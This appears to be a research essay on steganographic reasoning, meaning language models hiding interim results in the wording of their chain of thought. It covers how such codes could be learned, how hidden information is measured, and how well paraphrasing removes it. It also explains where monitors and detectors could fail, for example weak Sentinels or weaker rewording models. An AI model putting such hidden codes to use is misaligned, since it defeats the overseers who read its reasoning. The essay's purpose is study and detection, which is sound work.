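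The fixed-text objection doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, or to the repeated selection of successful chains in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. Roger and Greenblatt compare a model that learns from its own writing to AlphaGo, the Go program that learned to play better than the people whose games it had studied. They add that the model has to be able to find the new behaviour by exploring, since training can't reward a code that never appears.

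### How a writer and a reader could learn together

The commenter also objected that the part of the network that writes the code and the part that reads it have to change together. Ordinary words don't have this problem, because a network learns from the same human text both to write "84" and to read it.

A small calculation shows how serious the problem is. Suppose the writing part chooses "so" with a probability of 0.5 + a when the result is odd and 0.5 − a when it is even. The reading part guesses "odd" with a probability of 0.5 + b after "so" and 0.5 − b after "therefore". Then

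chance of a correct guess = 0.5 + 2ab

As the commenter points out, neither lean helps if the other is zero. But two leans of 0.05 in matching directions make the guess right 50.5% of the time, rather than 50%. Strengthening either lean then helps a little, and helps more as the other grows.

Gwern's reply to Roger relies on this kind of growth. A large network contains a huge number of accidental links between words and answers, and reinforcement learning can strengthen both the choice of a word and the response to it at the same time.

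Philosophers and mathematicians have studied a simplified version of this process called a signaling game, which David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender sees which of several states holds and picks a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. The signals have no meaning at the start, and both players get a reward if the act matches the state.

*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes the learning rule with urns. With two states, "odd" and "even", the sender has an urn for each state, each containing one ball marked "so" and one marked "therefore". The receiver has an urn for each word, each containing one ball marked "odd" and one marked "even". Each player draws from the urn that fits the situation. After a success, each puts the ball back and adds another like it.

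At first they succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the state is odd, the sender draws "so" and the receiver draws "odd". Each adds a ball. They now succeed 61% of the time when the state is odd and 42% when it is even. The average is 51.4%, so one lucky round has slightly improved the code without either player planning it.

An earlier proof showed that with two states and two signals, this process ends in a perfect code. So a code can form even when both sides have to change together. Unlike in Gwern's example with "a" and "an", the sender's choice of word can depend on the result from the start, because the sender has a separate urn for each state.

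With more states, learning can get stuck. Hu and colleagues prove that the average success rate tends to rise and then level off, but the players may end up with a flawed code. Suppose there are five results and five words. If two results share one word while another result has two words to itself, the receiver is right 80% of the time, and the players may never find a better code. By the error arithmetic, a code that is right 80% of the time would be almost useless after ten rounds.

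A language model also learns under harder conditions than these players. They write only signals and get a reward after each one, while a model usually gets one score for a whole text. The players have no open way to tell each other the state, but a model could state the result openly.

The single score matters most for long chains. If each of n handovers is right with a probability of 0.5 + 2ab, the final value is right with a probability of

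0.5 + 0.5 (4ab)ⁿ

With both leans at 0.05, one handover gives 50.5%, and distinguishing this from chance would take about 40,000 scored texts. Two handovers give 50.005%, which would take about 400 million. At ten handovers the advantage is far too small to matter. So training can reward a weak early version of a code that passes on one result, but gives almost no reward for one that passes results along a long chain. A long chain can develop only if each handover is already fairly reliable, perhaps because the model learned it on shorter problems.

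### Codes made of several words

Gwern's code starts with one small word and grows to 25 bits, which assumes that the part of the model that reads the code can build on what it has already learned.

Freeborn (2025) explains in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* that receivers in standard signaling games can't learn what each signal means separately. Suppose one signal indicates whether a professor is wearing a dress or a suit, and a second indicates whether it is red or blue. The standard receiver learns a separate response to each of the four combinations. It never learns that the second signal is about colour, so if it forgets what the first one means, it can't use the second either.

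A four-digit number can be stored in 14 two-way choices. A receiver that learned each combination of choices separately would have to learn 16,384 of them. If it instead learned the meaning of each individual choice, it would need only 28 associations, two for each choice.

Freeborn shows that a fairly simple change to the receiver is enough to overcome this obstacle. The receiver is rewarded for the whole signal but also learns from each part, and Freeborn notes that one version can be interpreted as a simple neural network. People also learn such codes easily in experiments. Language models already learn from human language how the parts of a sentence combine, so this obstacle probably matters less for them than the need for reliable handovers.

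### Inheriting a code from training text

Gwern argued that a code needs to arise only once. If one model develops a code and its writing ends up in the training text of later models, training on that text encourages them to learn the code, even without reinforcement learning.

Here, training on fixed text helps the new network learn the code. Suppose an older model's answers end in a four-digit number that the new network can't work out, and the wording before each number encodes it. Learning to read the code can reduce the new network's surprisal by up to 13.3 bits per answer, even when the older model was wrong, because the task is to predict what it wrote. Where the new network can work out the result, it can also predict the code words better by learning how the older model chose them. The text already contains both the coded wording and the numbers, so the new network can learn to read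 or write the code without first learning to do the other.

A model could learn such a code from other models' text only if one of them had already developed it and enough of the text contained it to make it worth learning. Much of the published text written by models consists of final answers, while a code for hidden reasoning would be in the chain of thought, which some companies don't show. Training one model on another's chains of thought, as DeepSeek did with the R1-Distill models, would be a more direct way to pass on a code.

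Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's preference from unrelated text, provide indirect evidence. The cat experiment used lists of numbers, but *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used ordinary sentences. A teacher instructed to love an animal reworded texts while keeping their meaning, and training on the results raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. Wording alone can therefore pass on a preference through training.

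Gwern also expected a code to spread between models that started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences do pass between different models, but much more weakly than between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from two different model families, 14% did, and the median gain among those was 2.5 points. Tang and colleagues also found that the abilities to pass on a preference and to pick one up develop separately during training, so some versions of a model were good teachers but poor students.

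Another of their tests shows how a preference differs from a working code. They replaced each number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, keeping only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, and in the OLMo models 5% to 36%. Much of the effect in the Pythia models therefore came from how often each number appeared. A fixed habit can show up in such frequencies, as Hamilton's fondness for "upon" did, but a code for interim results can't work this way, because each word has to depend on the result at that moment. Drawing the words at random would destroy the code.

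The traits were also simple. According to Nature Asia's summary of the work, Cloud and colleagues think further research is needed to learn how more complex traits could pass from model to model. So the experiments support the first step of Gwern's argument, that training can pick up patterns in wording that people miss, but they do not show a model inheriting a method of calculation.

### What models have learned so far

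In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt taught a model a simple code, and it scored 80% on a task where a model that answered directly scored 54%. This supports the premises that a model can write a result into its wording and read it back. But the model had to pass only one result to one later answer, so errors could not build up.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that steganographic reasoning is much harder for models to learn than steganographic messaging or ciphered reasoning, but that they can learn it where the visible task leaves many arbitrary choices.

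A model has the same free choices of wording whether it hides a message or a calculation in a given kind of text. If it can use those choices for a message but not for a calculation, lack of room can't be the reason. The low-information argument therefore does not explain why steganographic reasoning is hard, and we can't conclude that it is easy just because a text has thousands of spare bits.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is doing everything within one forward pass. Models can handle reading, updating and writing when they have nothing else to do, and they can hide a given value while writing ordinary text. Doing both at once may need mechanisms inside the network that learning either skill alone does not create. They offer this as a hypothesis, which their experiments did not test.

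It would account for the exception. When a choice is arbitrary, any option suits the visible text, so the network can use the whole pass for the hidden calculation. Choosing between "so" and "but" takes up part of the pass, because the network has to work out how two sentences are related. Each choice might hold 1 bit, but the arbitrary one would be much easier to use.

This changes which free choices deserve attention. Connectives are among the most promising places for a code by entropy alone, but the visible argument changes direction there, so the network is probably doing a lot of other computation at those points. A variable name in a program, or the number someone picks to test a formula, may be just as unpredictable and matter far less to the rest of the text. Schulz and colleagues point out that the records of AI agents at work contain many such choices.

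Training cannot raise the limit on how much information a predictable word can hold, but the difficulty of learning a code is a less permanent obstacle. Schulz and colleagues report no known case of steganographic reasoning in a model that a company has released, though Gwern had expected one within a few years. They see their results as a rough upper limit on what current models can learn, because they deliberately tried to elicit the behaviour and kept the hidden tasks simple. They add that this limit could be too low, because an easier code that suits any text might exist and because their most intensive training used models below the frontier. Where models differed in the same test, the more capable ones learned the behaviour.

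## Ways to measure hidden information in text

To find steganographic reasoning in a real model, researchers need a way to distinguish text that stores a hidden result from text that doesn't. To do this, they have measured the probabilities of the words, compared the text with a sample of clean text, planted a message and tried to recover it, and compared how much the same text helps two readers.

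### Total surprisal

The simplest measure needs only the text and a model that predicts each token from the ones before it. One adds up the surprisals:

total surprisal = −Σ log₂ p(token) = −log₂ P(text)

This sum is a ceiling on what the text can tell a reader about anything else. Suppose a reader gives some result m the probability P(m) before reading the text and P(m | text) afterwards. By Bayes' rule,

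log₂ [P(m | text) / P(m)] = log₂ [P(text | m) / P(text)]

The left side is the information the reader has gained about m. Since P(text | m) is at most 1, the right side is at most −log₂ P(text), the total surprisal. As in the low-information argument, the probabilities must be those of a reader who doesn't already know the result.

A high upper bound on hidden information doesn't show that the text contains any. If "so" and "therefore" are equally likely, choosing between them 20 times adds 20 bits of surprisal, whether the writer tosses a coin each time or bases each choice on a running total.

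Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 521 bits for an average maths answer is a ceiling of this kind. It is a sum of entropies, which has the same average over many sampled texts as total surprisal but depends less on which words happen to be sampled.

The ceiling also depends on which model makes the predictions, and it includes information stated openly in the text. If a weak model gives the correct total "1764" a probability of one in a thousand, the number adds about 10 bits, even though anyone can read it. Total surprisal is therefore most useful for ruling codes out. For example, a text with 5 bits of surprisal can't store a four-digit number.

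### Comparison with normal text

The classical definition of secure steganography comes from Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. Cachin starts from Simmons's prisoners and treats the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden sees a letter and has to decide whether it came from the distribution of ordinary letters, P_C, or from the distribution of letters with a hidden message, P_S. The method of hiding is ε-secure if

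KL(P_C ‖ P_S) ≤ ε

If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls this perfectly secure, because the warden can do no better than guess.

For larger values, ε limits how well any warden can detect hidden messages. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^−ε. If ε is 1 bit, the warden misses at least half of the hidden messages, and if it is 0.1 bits, at least 93%. The divergences of independent letters add up, so 100 letters at 0.1 bits each total 10 bits, and the warden's minimum chance of missing the whole set drops to about one in a thousand.

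A second version of the definition allows for outside information that everyone has, such as the news or the weather. For a chain of thought, the question is information of this kind. Take again the model that leans 90 to 10 towards "so" when a total is odd and towards "therefore" when it is even. A warden who can't work out the total sees both words equally often, so the divergence is zero. A warden who has worked it out compares a 50-to-50 choice with a 90-to-10 one, and the divergence is

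0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.74 bits

(The KL penalty for the same habit was 0.53 bits. It differs because training averages over the model's own text, while Cachin's measure averages over ordinary text.) If the warden accepts a fixed rate of false alarms, each further choice in the long run multiplies the lowest achievable miss rate by about 0.6. The code is therefore perfectly secure against the first warden, but the second can detect it quite easily over a few dozen sentences.

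Cachin warns that the definition's usefulness depends on how accurately it models ordinary text. For example, if the model assumes that prisoners normally send each other strings of random digits, encrypted messages count as perfectly secure because they also look random, but a real warden would not let prisoners exchange random digits.

For language models, the main difficulty is finding ordinary text to compare against. A researcher would need a sample of reasoning known to be free of codes. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this is circular, because collecting the sample requires already knowing which texts contain a code. They add that normal reasoning differs a lot between models and training methods, so a sample from one model may be a poor standard for another. Text from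 the same model before reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because that training also changes a model's style for reasons unrelated to codes.

Researchers often ask another language model whether the text looks suspicious or hard to follow. Anwar and colleagues consider this method unreliable because it can flag ordinary text and miss hidden information.

### Recovering a planted message

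Roger and Greenblatt did not need a clean sample because they chose the hidden message themselves. They gave an encoding program a question and a random string of bits to hide in its answer. A decoding program then read the answer and guessed the string. They also scored the quality of the answers, because training would tend to remove a code that made answers worse.

Call the true message M and the guess G. The mutual information between them is

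I(M; G) = H(M) − H(M | G)

Mutual information is the same drop in uncertainty that we used earlier to measure how much information a word carries about an interim result. For a random message of n bits, the initial uncertainty H(M) is n bits. A guess that is always right removes all of it, so the mutual information is n bits. The mutual information is zero if the guess is unrelated to the message.

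Measuring the remaining uncertainty directly would take far too many trials. A 30-bit message has about a billion possible values, and Roger and Greenblatt had around 250 questions in each of their two sets. They therefore recorded only f, the share of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly. They assumed that each failure was equally likely to produce any of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong messages. The estimate is then

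C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The two subtracted terms are the entropy of the guess for someone who knows the true message. The first comes from the right guess, which has probability f, and the second from the wrong guesses, which share the remaining probability equally.

For 4-bit messages of which the decoder recovers half,

C = 4 − 0.5 × log₂ 2 − 0.5 × log₂ 30 = 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits

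If the decoder recovers half of all 4-bit messages, the estimate is nearly one bit less than half of 4 bits, because the decoder's output doesn't show which guesses are right. This uncertainty matters less for long messages. If the decoder recovers half of all 30-bit messages, the estimate is 14 bits, close to half of 30. A decoder that guesses blindly at 4-bit messages is right one time in 16, and the formula correctly gives zero.

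The estimate can be too low because it counts a nearly correct guess as completely wrong. Suppose the decoder always gets the first three bits right and guesses the fourth at random. It recovers half the messages perfectly, so the estimate is again 1.05 bits, but the decoder has received 3 bits. For random messages, Fano's inequality guarantees that the estimate never exceeds the true figure, apart from chance variation in f.

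Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates. One treats every bit as a separate channel with its own error rate. It is correct for the last example but too low when all the bits in a message survive or fail together. The table compares this estimate with the main one for three kinds of error in 4-bit messages.

| What the decoder gets | True information (bits) | Estimate from f | Estimate bit by bit |
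|---|---|---|---|
| Half the messages intact, half scrambled | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Three bits always right, one random | 3 | 1.05 | 3 |
| One bit always wrong, at a random place | 2 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

The other estimate groups the guesses by how many bits are wrong. It gave the highest figures, mostly because it fitted chance patterns in small samples. On 256 random 30-bit messages, it gave 0.1 bits when the true figure was zero. Roger and Greenblatt report that the choice of estimate had little effect on their overall results.

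Some methods could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. A typical answer has hundreds of bits of entropy, which is the upper limit for any possible code. The recovered message only shows how much a particular code achieved with a particular decoder.

The method can overestimate what a model would do by itself, because a human-written program can use many serial steps and its encoder and decoder can share a key set in advance. Roger and Greenblatt warn that it could also underestimate this, since a model after long training might find irregularities in language that no human programmer would think of.

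A planted message shows that a text can carry hidden information, but not whether a model hides any without being asked. To look for that, one could try to predict a real interim result, such as a running total, from the connectives in ordinary reasoning. Success would not prove that the model uses a code, because results also affect word choice in ordinary writing. For example, a writer is more likely to put "but" or "wait" after a surprising total.

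### Information that a particular reader can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a text. Such a reader could work out the answer to "What is 4,127 × 6,389?" from the question alone. Given the question, the mutual information between the chain of thought and the answer is therefore zero, however much the working helps a real reader.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure of information that accounts for the reader's limited computing power. Its example is a set of encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. In Shannon's theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the plans because a reader with enough computing power could decrypt them, even though a reader without that power learns almost nothing.

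Their definition starts with a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Let Y be the thing to predict and X the text. The reader's remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average surprisal of Y that any rule in V can achieve after seeing X. The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without the text:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The set V must also let the reader ignore the text. Usable information is then never negative, because a reader who can't use the text can predict as if it were not there. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

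With the code that always uses "so" for odd totals and "therefore" for even ones, the usable information depends on the reader's rules. If both kinds of total are equally common, a reader who can't work out the total starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is odd or even. If the reader's rules include the code, seeing the word removes this uncertainty, so the usable information is 1 bit. If all the reader's rules treat the two words as equivalent, the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the usable information is zero. The mutual information between the word and whether the total is odd or even is 1 bit in both cases.

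Usable information can also grow through computation. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's theory, but it makes the content usable to someone who couldn't decrypt it. A chain of thought does something similar when it works out a multiplication and writes down the product. The measure also depends on direction. A reader given two large prime numbers can easily find their product, but the same reader given only the product can learn very little about the primes.

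Xu and colleagues prove that samples give a reliable estimate of usable information if V is not too complex. The error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. This is an advantage over mutual information, which is very hard to estimate for long and complicated data.

A high value is not evidence of a code, because a clear, honest explanation also contains a lot of usable information. Finding a code requires looking for information that some readers can use and others can't.

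### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues measure hidden information by comparing two readers of a text. The Receiver may know a code, while the Sentinel should be about equally able but not know it. For steganographic reasoning, the Receiver is the same model that wrote the text.

They replace surprisal with a score that suits the task, such as accuracy, because probabilities from different language models are hard to compare and vary with each model's style. Each reader answers a set of questions without the text and then with it. Both have to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning of their own. The usable information is the gain in accuracy:

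gain = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it

The steganographic gap is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's. Dividing it by the Receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

normalised gap = 1 − (Sentinel's gain / Receiver's gain)

In one of their tests, a text raised the Receiver's accuracy by 0.52, or 52 percentage points, and the Sentinel's by 0.37. The gap is 0.15, and the normalised gap is

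1 − 0.37 / 0.52 = 0.29

So the Sentinel gained about 29% less from the text than the Receiver did. A normalised gap of 1 would mean that only the Receiver benefited. The ratio can be misleading when both gains are small. If the Receiver gains 0.02 and the Sentinel 0.01, the normalised gap is 0.5, but the difference is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

The gap measures how useful the hidden information is, so it can't be converted directly into bits. One hidden bit that answers a yes-or-no question can produce a large gap, while a thousand hidden bits unrelated to the question produce none.

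### How the gap behaved in tests

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on texts in which they knew how much each reader could decode. The example with gains of 0.52 and 0.37 comes from a task where a model has to work out which way up a coin is after a series of flips. The Sentinel knew part of the code in that example, and the normalised gap rose to 0.92 with a Sentinel that knew none of it. The gap was close to zero when the Receiver and the Sentinel were the same model. For a pair with no code, it was 0.01, with gains of 0.35 and 0.34.

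The number of code words a Sentinel lacked did not predict the normalised gap well. In two pairings, the Sentinel lacked two of the Receiver's code words, but the gap was 0.29 in one and 0.70 in the other. Anwar and colleagues conclude that one has to measure what a Sentinel can extract rather than infer it from a description of the code.

In another test, both readers were the same model, but the Sentinel got a copy with some of the words unreadable. The gap rose smoothly from 0 when every word was readable to 1 when none was. This supports using the gap to measure how much information is hidden, as well as whether any is.

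The same text can also have a large gap for one question and none for another. When the readable parts included all the numbers, the Sentinel could still use the text to solve the problem, and the gap stayed near zero. When Anwar and colleagues asked instead whether the text contained remarks about being tested, the gap rose sharply as more words became unreadable. Checking only for the final answer could therefore miss other hidden information. Anwar and colleagues suggest testing many questions, chosen according to what one is worried about.

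Weaker Sentinels sometimes produced negative gaps. A 3-billion-parameter Sentinel gained more from mostly readable text than the 14-billion-parameter Receiver did, because it was worse at the task without it. If a text raised the Receiver's accuracy from 60% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 30% to 75%, the gains would be 30 and 45 points, and the normalised gap would be −0.5. A weak Sentinel's extra gain from the readable parts of a text could therefore cancel out the positive gap that a real code would produce.

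The opposite error is a positive gap when the text contains no code. This can happen if the Sentinel can't follow a difficult argument and so gains less from it than the Receiver does. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several Sentinels of different abilities. A gap that remains with very capable Sentinels is better evidence of a code.

In a test with a version of GPT-4.1 that wrote coded text, Sentinels based on ordinary GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family can partly decode each other's text, though they also consider that stricter safeguards in GPT-5 may have affected the result. When a Sentinel had more tokens to think about the text, it worked out the code more often and the gap shrank.

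In another case, a model summarized loan applications, and the tone of its summaries indicated what the decision should be. With a summary, both the Receiver and the Sentinel, an ordinary version of the same model, predicted the decision about 88% of the time. The summary raised the Receiver's accuracy by 11 points and the Sentinel's by about twice as much, so the normalised gap was −1. By this definition the tone was not steganographic, because the Sentinel could read it without special training.

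A person checking a summary for facts might overlook its tone. If both readers are language models, a signal that only models detect will produce no gap between them. When the concern is whether people can follow the text, Anwar and colleagues suggest using people, or models that approximate human understanding, as the Sentinel.

This test can also miss a code when the chain of thought states the final answer. If the text ends with "the answer is 1764", any Sentinel can copy the number, so the gap will be near zero even if the model used a code to compute the answer. To measure hidden computation, a researcher would have to cut the text off before the answer appears.

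### Earlier experiments on parts of a chain of thought

The four measures apply to whole texts, but the claim about "the" and "is" concerns particular words. A more direct test would be to change only those words and check whether the model's answers get worse. No published study seems to have compared function words, synonyms and content choices in this way, although several have run similar tests.

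Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, deleted tokens from solutions one at a time, each time choosing the token whose removal least reduced the probability a model gave to the rest of the solution and the correct answer. They then grouped the tokens of 1,000 school maths solutions by function. Mathematical symbols survived longest, and pronouns and other references disappeared early. Grammatical words disappeared at close to the average rate, which is surprising if they contribute nothing. However, the procedure also favours keeping text that reads normally, so a word may have survived because the sentence looked wrong without it. When they chose deletions using only the probability of the answer, the differences between token types shrank.

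*Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ranked tokens by importance and found that the lowest-ranked ones were mostly function words, while nouns, verbs and other content words were more common near the top.

Deleting a word also removes its position, where the network may do useful computation. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) compared deleting function words with blocking the network's attention to and from them, which leaves their positions in place. Deletion did more harm overall. A test of the information in the words themselves should therefore replace them instead of deleting them. Singh and Hakkani-Tür mention replacement as a possible extension of their method.

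Replacing parts of a chain of thought can show that a model uses the results it states openly. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) randomly changed some of the values and found that the later steps and the final answer changed to match. Keeping only the tokens that stored intermediate results preserved most of the model's ability.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had a model rewrite individual sentences of its own reasoning. They stopped the model just before a sentence and generated 100 continuations with a new sentence in its place, then another 100 that kept the original. They measured the sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in the two sets. On hard maths problems, sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those in which it did calculations.

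They counted only new sentences whose meaning differed from the original, because they wanted to know the effect of the content. A test of wording would need to count only new sentences with the same meaning as the original.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, replaced sentences in a model's reasoning in scenarios where it had to decide how to act. Replacements written by hand or copied from other reasoning had effects close to zero, and the model often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences that the model itself might have written at that point had larger effects. The model also tended to restate an idea after the researchers removed it, so they had to remove it repeatedly until it stayed out of the text.

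One of their experiments shows that text can carry a hidden influence without a secret code. They gave a model exam questions with a hint and chose 40 chains of thought that led to the hinted answer but didn't mention the hint. They then copied the first part of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so the hint's influence must have come through the copied text.

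The hint's influence usually built up gradually and was not concentrated in any one sentence. Macar and colleagues explain it as the sum of many small nudges, such as changes in which facts the model recalled. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

### A proposed test of the function-word claim

The following design combines these methods. It is a proposal, and its expected results are predictions.

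A researcher would first collect chains of thought and remove any statement of the final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) explains that an answer stated in the last step can dominate the results of tests that corrupt a chain of thought, because the model may just copy that answer.

The researcher would then make four altered copies of each text and have the model answer from each one.

| Words changed | Example | Expected effect if there is no code |
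|---|---|---|
| Function words only | "the number that we need" becomes "the number which we need" | None beyond the control |
| Synonyms only | "large" becomes "big" | None beyond the control |
| Content choices only | a formula tested on 41 instead of 37, with the working redone | Possible, for reasons a reader can follow |
| Random words, as a control | the same number of changes, spread over all types of word | Shows the harm from disturbing the text |

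The control is essential because a language model can do badly on altered text for reasons unrelated to a code. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) shuffled the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of maths problems. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the tokens did as much harm as erasing the whole chain. The control's random changes should therefore leave the sentences grammatical and the stated results correct, or they would do enough damage to hide any effect of the other changes.

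The researcher should match the copies for added surprisal as well as for the number of changes. Replacing a 99%-likely word with its 1%-likely alternative adds 6.63 bits of surprisal, while swapping two equally likely synonyms adds none. Ten changes of the first kind would add 66 bits and make the text look very strange. The low-information argument applies only to predictable function words, so the researcher should analyse them separately from those with ready substitutes, such as "since" and "because".

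The results of Macar and colleagues support using replacement words that the model might have written itself. But if the model follows a strict code, such as always writing "so" when a total is odd, it will choose "so" again and the code will survive. The replacements could instead come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, with a rule that each new word must differ from the old one. These words would still be fairly natural for the trained model, but they would not follow a code that it learned later.

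The researcher should also change every suitable word of a type at once. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that its researchers learned little from changing single steps, apparently because the model could recover the answer from other steps. Similarly, if a code stored each value three times, the model could still recover the value after a single change. A change may therefore have no effect on the answer only because the text contains another copy of the information.

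If the synonym changes reduced accuracy much more than the matched control did, that would suggest the model had relied on its exact wording. A second model of similar ability could read the same copies. If its accuracy fell just as much, the changes had probably made the text harder to follow in general. If only the original model did worse, the wording would be more likely to contain a code. A similar drop from changing the predictable function words would be evidence against the low-information argument, although changing those words also alters the computation at their positions.

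Changes to content are the hardest to interpret, because a different example can lead to a different argument without any hidden information. They would be most informative when the changed detail should not affect the answer, such as the name of a variable.

The hinted texts that Macar and colleagues used could show whether the test is sensitive enough, because they are known to carry an influence without any mention of it. If changing one type of word in them stopped the model from favouring the hinted answer, that type of word probably carried part of the influence. If no change made a difference, the influence may lie in the choice of facts and steps, or the test may be too weak.

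The experiment would need many runs. If a model is right 80% of the time, 100 answers give a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect only large effects. Detecting a 5-point drop at two standard errors takes about 500 answers from each copy, and a 1-point drop takes about 13,000. Using the same questions for every copy would reduce these numbers, because some of the variation between questions would cancel out.

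## What happens when the wording is changed

In the paraphrase test, a second model rewords a chain of thought while keeping its meaning, and researchers measure how far accuracy falls. Suppose the first model records whether a total is odd or even by choosing between "so" and "therefore". If the rewording replaces each of these words with one of the two at random, a later step that relies on them has to guess, so the model should make more mistakes. If the model never used the words this way, the rewording should make no difference.

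A drop in accuracy after rewording means little unless it is compared with the total gain from reasoning. If a model gets 30% of questions right without any reasoning, 80% with its own chain of thought and 75% with a reworded one, the reasoning adds 50 points, and the wording that the rewrite changed accounts for at most 5 of them. This comparison would not detect a code in a feature that the rewrite left unchanged.

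### A test on short chains of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as school science, algebra and logic. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, which averaged only four sentences each.

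Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the original model continued from the reworded part and gave an answer. The rewording model never saw the question, which made it less likely to add reasoning of its own. They did not reword whole chains, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and the original model could have copied it.

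Accuracy with reworded text closely matched accuracy with the original text on almost all the tasks, however much of the chain they had reworded.

They also plotted how often the model reached the same answer as it had with its original text. If the wording contains no code, this curve should rise as the reworded part gets longer, because the model has less of the argument left to write. If it does contain a code, rewording only part of the text destroys the results stored there and the model has to work them out again, so the curve should stay flat or fall. The curve rose smoothly for most tasks, with slight exceptions for the algebra and logic questions, where the curves for six-sentence chains were flatter in the early sentences.

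The flat stretches may occur because the early sentences do little to settle the answer, so rewording them has little effect. In another test, Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and asked the model to answer immediately. On the algebra questions, it rarely gave the answer it reached with the full chain until the last two sentences were in place.

A greater weakness is that reasoning barely helped on most of these tasks, so there was little gain for a hidden code to explain. Reasoning raised accuracy on the algebra questions from 28% to 43%, but on the other seven tasks its effect ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The result is therefore good evidence about one chat model doing algebra in a few sentences, but it may not apply to later reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens and have had far more reinforcement learning.

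### How much hidden information survives

A paraphrase test on a real model shows whether accuracy depends on the wording. Roger and Greenblatt instead planted coded messages and tested how much information the code could still carry after rewording. Rewording almost always cut this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This result depends on the rewording model seeing the question and keeping only what is relevant to it, and on graders marking down answers that look abnormal.

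A kilobyte is about 250 tokens, so 3 bits per kilobyte is 0.012 bits per token. Reworded text therefore holds slightly less per token than text made up entirely of nearly certain words, which can hold 0.014 bits each. At 0.012 bits per token, a 100-layer model that had to pass on a four-digit number 99 times would need about 110,000 tokens, compared with about 4,400 in ordinary reasoning text.

The figure is for the best codes that Roger and Greenblatt could build, so a better code might keep more after rewording. Rewording hardly lowered the quality of maths answers, but on general requests graders preferred the reworded answers 8% less often. Roger and Greenblatt expect the loss of quality to be small where a strong model's main advantage is its ideas, and larger where the exact words matter, as in poetry.

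Their method requires a weaker model to do the rewording. In their maths test, GPT-3.5 reworded the answers of the stronger GPT-4, and the reworded answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers. The researchers warn that this may not last if the gap between the best model and the best trusted rewording model grows.

### Training a model on reworded reasoning

In 2025 Roger ran a larger test at Anthropic, on an early version of the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He collected 10,000 chains of thought in which the model solved a maths problem correctly, then used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reword them. He trained one copy of the base model (the network before reinforcement learning) to imitate the original chains and another to imitate the reworded ones.

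If the original chains contained a useful code, the copy trained on them should score higher than the copy trained on the reworded chains, because only the first copy could learn the code. The two copies had nearly the same accuracy on 1,500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

The rewording model followed rules that gave every text a common style, and it sampled its words at random. Remarks in the original about overcomplicating the problem tended to become stock phrases such as "This is wrong. Let's try something different." Some of these changes also altered the meaning. In one example, the original correctly gave the cosecant of 330° as −2 and then double-checked it, but the rewrite called this result wrong before checking it. The scores stayed close despite such errors.

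Roger varied the experiment in several ways.

- He had the rewording model work on one section at a time, which made the style less consistent. Accuracy was slightly lower.
- He trained four weaker base models on both kinds of text. They scored much lower overall, but the rewording again made little difference.
- He deleted words at random before training one of the weaker models. Deleting 5% of them lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more.
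- He trained models to write nothing before the answer, or to count from 1 to 3,000. Both did badly.

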